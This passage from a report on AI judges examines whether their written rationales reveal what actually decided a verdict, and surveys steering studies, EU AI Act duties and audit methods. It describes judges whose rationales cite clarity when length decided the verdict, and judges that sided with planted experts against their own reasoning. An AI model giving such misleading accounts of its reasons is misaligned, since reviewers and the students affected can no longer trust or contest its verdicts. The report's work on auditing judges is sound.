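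The comparison with GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that activations reveal more than the text does. The activation classifier was tested on new benchmarks, but it had trained on thousands of labeled examples with the same seven cues, while GPT-4o-mini had no labeled examples. A text classifier trained on those examples could easily learn that a note about unimpressed reviewers predicts a lower score. The activations also come from the moment before the judge outputs its score, so the classifier may partly be detecting the low score itself.

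### Steering away from self-preference

Self-preference is a clearer example of a direction that changes verdicts without isolating a bias. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better. When Llama chose its own summary, the choice counted as justified if the vote agreed.

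The researchers made steering directions in two ways. One takes the average activations from unbiased choices and subtracts the average from biased ones. The other starts with an arbitrary direction and adjusts it until adding it to the judge's activations makes the judge choose the rival's summary in a set of biased cases. They built each kind from prompts that named the author and from prompts that didn't. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed. An ideal method would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the other two.

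| Method | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Justified choice of rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors named | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Adjusted direction, authors named | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Adjusted direction, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

Three of the four directions corrected 97% of the unjustified choices, the result the paper emphasizes. But the two average-difference directions also reversed nearly all the justified choices of Llama's own summary. They seem to push the judge toward the rival's summary whether or not it is better. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the biased verdicts but kept about nine in ten of the good ones.

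Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a pattern that no single direction can capture. They also say that order bias may have interfered, even though they discarded pairs whose verdict changed with the order. A simpler explanation for the average-difference results is that biased and unbiased choices differ in which summary the judge picked, so the average difference largely represents that choice. Choosing examples by their scores causes the same problem.

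### Output formats and the underlying judgment

A judge's verdict can also depend on the answer format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, and answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The paper cites this as a case of one model treating the same content differently, though a 3 doesn't clearly contradict a "No".

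To find the source of such differences, the researchers looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections between components that account for a behavior. They compared runs on pairs of prompts that should get different ratings, and estimated each connection's importance by multiplying the difference in activations by how sensitive the rating is to a small change at the connection's receiving end. This is also a form of attribution, but it includes effects that pass through later components. They then tested the estimates by intervening, and in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections brought back nearly all of the original difference in ratings.

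The circuits for ratings and for yes-or-no answers overlapped in the middle and late layers. Feldhus and colleagues call the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the remaining parts Task Formatters. They propose that a judge forms one assessment and then converts it into the requested format, and that the conversion causes the inconsistency.

If so, copying the Latent Evaluator's activations from a prompt with a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt should turn a "No" into a "Yes". For Qwen2.5 7B, this worked at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks and 66% of the time on the fifth. For the other four models, it worked at least half the time in only 3 of 19 tests. The researchers attribute these failures mostly to the Task Formatters, but acknowledge that the assessment itself might depend on the format in those cases.

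They also checked whether the Latent Evaluator is specific to judging. Removing it destroyed the models' ratings, but in four of the five models it usually did less damage to factual knowledge than removing random components. In some cases this is weak evidence of specificity, because removing random components did so much damage. Qwen2.5 7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the Latent Evaluator and to about 20% without the random components, no better than guessing among four options.

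A rationale is another kind of output, so a judge might also form an assessment and then convert it into a verdict and a rationale separately. Feldhus and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to written reasoning. If it does, a verdict and a rationale could agree because both come from the same assessment, without either one causing the other.

### A sufficient cause and the usual cause

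Steering shows that a change along a direction is enough to move a score, but not that the judge normally uses that direction. Xu and colleagues accept this and claim only that their directions are sufficient. In their experiments, steering moved scores about twice as far as the written cues did, so at that strength the activations may be in a state that no real answer produces.

A *mediation* test would come closer to showing what the judge normally does. The researcher leaves the cue in the prompt but holds the activations along the direction at the value they have without the cue. Then

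share of the effect that passes through the direction = (effect of the cue − effect with the direction held fixed) / effect of the cue.

Suppose a note about unimpressed reviewers lowers a score by 1.5 points, but by only 0.5 when we hold the activation along the direction at its value without the note. Two-thirds of the effect then passes through the direction. This method cancels only the change the note caused in that particular case, unlike subtracting a fixed amount chosen to give the best correction.

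### Connecting a cause to a rationale

The judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge* output only a number by default, so they give no rationale to compare with the causes of their scores. Xu and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before scoring. This didn't reduce the average penalty for unfavorable cues under the lenient prompt (0.86 points with reasoning, 0.75 without) and barely changed it under the strict one (0.35 with, 0.36 without). But they don't report whether the reasoning mentioned the cues, and outside researchers can't steer GPT-4.1 because its activations aren't public.

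An experiment combining the two would use an open-weight judge that writes a rationale before its verdict. In the egg example, the researcher would collect pairs of answers where padding reverses the verdict but the rationale cites clarity. They would use other pairs to find a direction for length in the judge's activations, then run a mediation test to confirm that much of the padding's effect on the verdict passes through it. Finally, they would have the judge write its rationale and verdict again with the activation along that direction held at its value for the unpadded answer.

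If the verdict returned to A and the praise for B's clarity disappeared too, the internal response to length must have produced both, since the two answers would be unchanged. If the verdict returned to A but the judge still called B clearer, clarity would not have been enough to decide it. The researcher would also need to fix a direction for clarity in the same way to see whether clarity affected the verdict too. If it did, the original rationale would be incomplete but would have named a real cause.

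A researcher could also vary the timing of the edit to learn how length affects the verdict. Holding the length direction fixed only while the judge writes its rationale would test whether length acts through the rationale, and holding it fixed only at the verdict would test whether length has a direct effect. These tests would extend Zaman and Srivastava's separation of direct and indirect effects from the text to the activations. To rule out chance, the researcher would need to repeat each edit with random directions and sample each rationale several times.

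## Rationales as audit trails

Most people who rely on an AI judge can't examine or edit its activations. They have only a file of verdicts and rationales, which they may later want to use to check a label, settle a complaint or satisfy a regulator. How much they can prove with the file depends on the question.

### The case for keeping rationales

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for written reasoning in AI judging. Its method trains an assistant to be harmless using about ten written principles instead of human labels for harmfulness. An AI judge reads two responses to a harmful prompt, along with one of the principles, and picks the better response.

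They argued that this is more transparent than relying on human labels. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of labels, and even if they publish them, nobody can summarize their combined effect. But people can read ten principles and the judge's step-by-step reasoning about how a principle applies. The reasoning also made larger models significantly more accurate on 438 comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

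Bai and colleagues also warned that using AI to supervise AI means further automating decisions and "quite possibly obscuring" them. Their answer was to have the AI write out its reasoning. But their accuracy results show only that reasoning helped the judge choose. Reasoning can do that without reporting everything that influenced the choice. Developers who can't make sense of 50,000 labels are also unlikely to read a rationale for each one.

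The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's AI law, makes a related argument for regulation. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example when applying for a job or a public benefit. A rationale seems to supply the missing explanation. A student who fails an essay exam and receives only a number has nothing specific to contest. If a rationale claims that the essay never answers the question, the student can point to the paragraph that does.

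### What EU law requires

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which the Commission says include scoring exams, sorting job applications and credit scoring. A judge that ranks chatbot answers for a benchmark would not normally count as high-risk, but the same model might if a university used it to grade essays.

Under *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs should help people spot risks and major changes, and monitor how the system works in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention written reasons. A judge could apparently meet the logging requirement while outputting only a score, and storing its rationales might not be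 enough without a record of the inputs.

Organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*. They must also provide competent human oversight and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions.

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as exam scoring and recruitment. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must explain it, and copying out the judge's rationale may not be enough. If an essay's length determined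 its grade but the rationale cites weak structure, the student receives a clear explanation that leaves out a main element of the decision.

EU lawmakers have postponed many of these duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules on logs and on organizations that use high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

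Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is not in the postponed part. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so Article 86 probably has little practical effect before then.

Detailed technical guidance is also scarce. Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems. It covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

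The 2026 regulation also gives the European Commission's AI Office more direct powers over the systems it supervises. The office can order companies to give it access to those systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents needed to check compliance. Access may prove more useful than explanations, because an inspector could rerun an AI judge with different inputs.

### How a biased label gets approved

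Suppose a reviewer checks a sample of a judge's labels before a developer uses them for training. In one case, the judge preferred egg answer B because it was longer, but cited its clear timing in the rationale. The reviewer sees that B's timing is clear and approves the label. Without a rationale, the reviewer would have had to compare the two answers and might have noticed that A gives the same instructions in fewer words.

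In the method that Bai and colleagues describe, the judge's choices then train a preference model, whose scores become the reward for training the assistant. The preference model learns only from which response won. If the longer answer wins thousands of pairs just because it is longer, the assistant learns to pad its answers, even though the reviewer approved a preference for clarity.

Reading more rationales wouldn't reveal a judge's bias, since each one might give a good reason for its verdict. The bias shows up only across many verdicts, for example in how often the longer answer wins when people consider the two equally good.

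### Do people notice wrong verdicts?

The limited evidence on how people respond to judges' explanations is not encouraging. Some human graders in the MT-bench study were willing to change their choices after reading GPT-4's judgments, but the reported rate doesn't separate cases where GPT-4 was right from cases where it was wrong. The speech translation study suggested that extra detail can make a wrong verdict more convincing.

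Neither study measured how often people catch a wrong verdict. To measure this, researchers would mix verdicts they know to be wrong with correct ones and show the rationales to only half of the reviewers. If reviewers with rationales approved more of the wrong verdicts, the rationales would be harmful. The correct verdicts are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

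### Using a second model as the reviewer

A second model can read far more rationales than a person can. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well three models check written reasoning. They started with 450 math solutions in which human annotators had marked every step correct. In each, a language model rewrote a single step near the middle so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps.

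In the first test, the models saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to find the bad step, if there was one. The table gives the percentage of altered and unaltered cases that each model flagged as faulty.

| Model | Single step, altered / unaltered | Whole solution, altered / unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 / 11.4 | 89.3 / 54.9 |
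| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 / 29.6 | 88.4 / 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 / 10.4 | 94.2 / 40.4 |

The models caught most of the errors but raised many false alarms on whole solutions. Suppose o4-mini reviewed 1,000 solutions, of which 100 contained an error. At these rates, it would flag about 94 of the faulty solutions and 364 of the sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. It identified the correct step in only 68% of the altered solutions, the best result of the three models.

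Mittal and Arike also tested whether models notice missing reasoning. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the models to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% deleted, the average scores stayed around 3. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had access to the deleted steps but was also one of the models under test. Some of the deleted steps may also have been easy for a reader to fill in. Still, the results give little reason to expect a model to notice what a rationale leaves out.

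These three models are no longer among the best, and newer ones may check math more reliably. But the task is easier in one respect than finding an unfaithful rationale. The altered solutions contain a visible error, whereas a rationale that praises B's clarity and omits B's length may contain no false statement. Mittal and Arike call a chain of reasoning faithful if each step follows from the ones before it and nothing essential is missing, which is closer to soundness.

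### Fluent reasoning can mislead the reviewer

A reviewing model may also trust a conclusion more because it comes with an argument. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models decide whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. On one set of 500 factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table gives rates for five of the models, calculated from the published results.

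| Reviewing model | Wrong answers accepted, without / with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% / 86% | 16% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% / 74% | 6% / 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% / 29% | 11% / 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% / 23% | 9% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% / 8% | 9% / 44% |

The weaker models accepted many more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong models can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence, citing the higher accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both models also rejected many more correct answers. Since over three-quarters of the answers were wrong, a model could raise its accuracy just by rejecting more answers, whether correct or not. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but the gap between how often it accepted correct and wrong answers shrank from 62 points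 to 48. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap grew from 46 points to 52, so its improvement was probably real but smaller than its accuracy suggests.

The answers and reasoning in this test came from the small model Qwen3 8B. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them instead, seeing the reasoning made every reviewing model more likely to accept the answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looked convincing even when the answer was wrong. This is worrying for anyone reviewing a strong judge, since its rationales will probably be well written too.

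A further experiment tested fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Placing them at the start reduced the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted from 24.4% to 1.0%. The answers had not changed, so the models' verdicts depended on how well the reasoning read. Placing the same statements at the end reduced GPT-4o's share only to 39.2%.

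The reviewing models had to give their verdicts without reasoning of their own, which may have made them easier to sway. They were also checking answers to questions, not a judge's verdicts. Even so, the results support having the reviewer compare the two answers before seeing the judge's verdict or rationale. If the reviewer picks a different winner, someone can use the rationale to find out why. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially from a second model, because two models that both favor longer answers will agree for the same bad reason.

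### What a reviewer can check in a rationale

A rationale is most useful when it contains specific claims about the answers. If the judge writes that answer A never mentions cold water, anyone can check by reading A. If the judge writes that B divided by 3,600 when it should have multiplied, a reviewer can redo the calculation. A rationale such as "B is clearer and more comprehensive" gives the reviewer much less to check.

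Quotations are even easier to check, because a simple program can search the answers for the quoted words. If the words aren't there, that is good evidence that the judge invented or garbled them. If the judge has to commit to its quotations before giving a verdict, a reviewer can also check whether the verdict matches them. But a real quotation shows only that the passage exists, and the judge may have ignored equally good passages in the other answer.

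Reviewers can also learn from a rationale that contradicts its verdict. If a judge lists three serious errors in A and none in B, then picks A, either the verdict is a mistake or something missing from the rationale decided it. The reviewer can find such cases without knowing what was missing. The judges that reached the right conclusion in writing and then sided with a planted expert produced this kind of contradiction. This check won't catch a judge that writes its reasons to fit its verdict, because the two will agree.

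What a reviewer can't do is infer from a rationale's silence that a factor had no influence. How much silence proves depends on how often the judge mentions a factor that did influence it. Let *m* be the chance of a mention when the factor changed the verdict, and *k* the chance when it didn't. Then

odds of influence after silence = odds of influence before × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *k*).

Suppose a date label decides 30% of a judge's verdicts, and the judge mentions the date in 5% of those cases and never otherwise. A reviewer who reads a rationale that doesn't mention the date should lower the probability that the date decided the verdict only from 30% to 29%. If the judge mentioned the date in 90% of those cases, a rationale without it would lower the probability to about 4%. The results for planted labels mostly resembled the first case, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that audits based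 on rationales would miss much of the bias from source labels.

### Testing what the judge does

An audit can avoid relying on the judge's explanations by changing the judge's inputs and recording its verdicts. The simplest version takes a random sample of answer pairs from the judge's actual work and runs each pair three times, twice unchanged and once with the answers in reverse order. Comparing the two unchanged runs shows how often the verdict changes by chance.

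The number of pairs depends on the purpose of the audit. If the verdict flips on a fraction *f* of all pairs, a sample of *n* pairs gives

chance of seeing at least one flip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*) / *n*).

If 10% of verdicts flip, a sample of 30 pairs has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one flip. But 30 pairs are too few to estimate the rate well, because the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 400 pairs, it is about 3 points.

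| Pairs | Chance of a flip if the rate is 10% | Chance of a flip if the rate is 2% | Margin of error at 10% | Upper limit if no pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 45% | 11 points | 9.5% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 6 points | 3.0% |
| 400 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 3 points | 0.7% |

The last column shows the highest flip rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no flips. Even if a test on 30 pairs finds no flips, order could still decide nearly one verdict in ten. A test this small can expose a badly biased judge, but it can't rule out a smaller bias.

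The rerun adds uncertainty. If swapping changes 10% of 400 verdicts and rerunning changes 4%, the difference is 6 points, with a margin of roughly 3.5. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor would learn less from 400 pairs drawn from 20 questions than from 400 pairs on different questions. If the auditor splits the pairs evenly to get separate results for four types of task, each group of 100 has a margin of about 6 points.

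To test whether labels influence the verdict, the auditor can swap only the labels, as Marioriyad and colleagues did. The labels should be ones that could appear in the judge's real work, such as filenames or model names. The auditor should count the flips in each direction as well as the net shift.

When a judge scores one text at a time, an auditor can't swap two answers, but could have the judge score the same exam essay with and without the student's name. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 400 essays are enough to estimate the name's average effect to within about 0.1 points.

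An auditor can test for length bias by sorting pairs that people have already judged into three groups: those where people preferred the longer answer, those where the answers are nearly equal in length, and those where people preferred the shorter answer. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of the first group, 75% of the second and 50% of the third, it is probably relying on length. The third group might also just be harder to judge, so the auditor should check how often a second person agrees with the first in each group. Padding an answer to see whether the verdict changes is a more direct test, though padding can change more than the length.

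The rationales become useful again once the auditor knows which verdicts flipped when the answers were swapped. If 40 of 400 pairs flip, the auditor can read the 80 rationales for those pairs and count how many mention the order of the answers. If none do, future users of this judge's rationales will know not to take the absence of any mention of order as evidence that order had no effect.

All of these tests depend on having the exact inputs. For each verdict, a developer would need to store:

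- the full prompt, including instructions, labels and the order of the answers
- the model's version, its provider and its settings
- the complete output, including any reasoning available to the developer.

An organization could also use this record to investigate a single complaint. If a student suspects that a name affected a grade, the university could score the same essay several times with the name and several times without it. Comparing the scores would test the suspicion directly, without relying on the original rationale.

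An audit covers only the cues that someone thought to change, and its results may not hold after the developer updates the model or edits the prompt. Probes might one day flag verdicts that depend on other cues, but only where the auditor has access to the judge's activations. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for judges that label training data, because a model trained on those labels could remain in use for years. Auditors can't rerun stored prompts if the judge is no longer available, so a developer who plans to retire a judge should audit it first.
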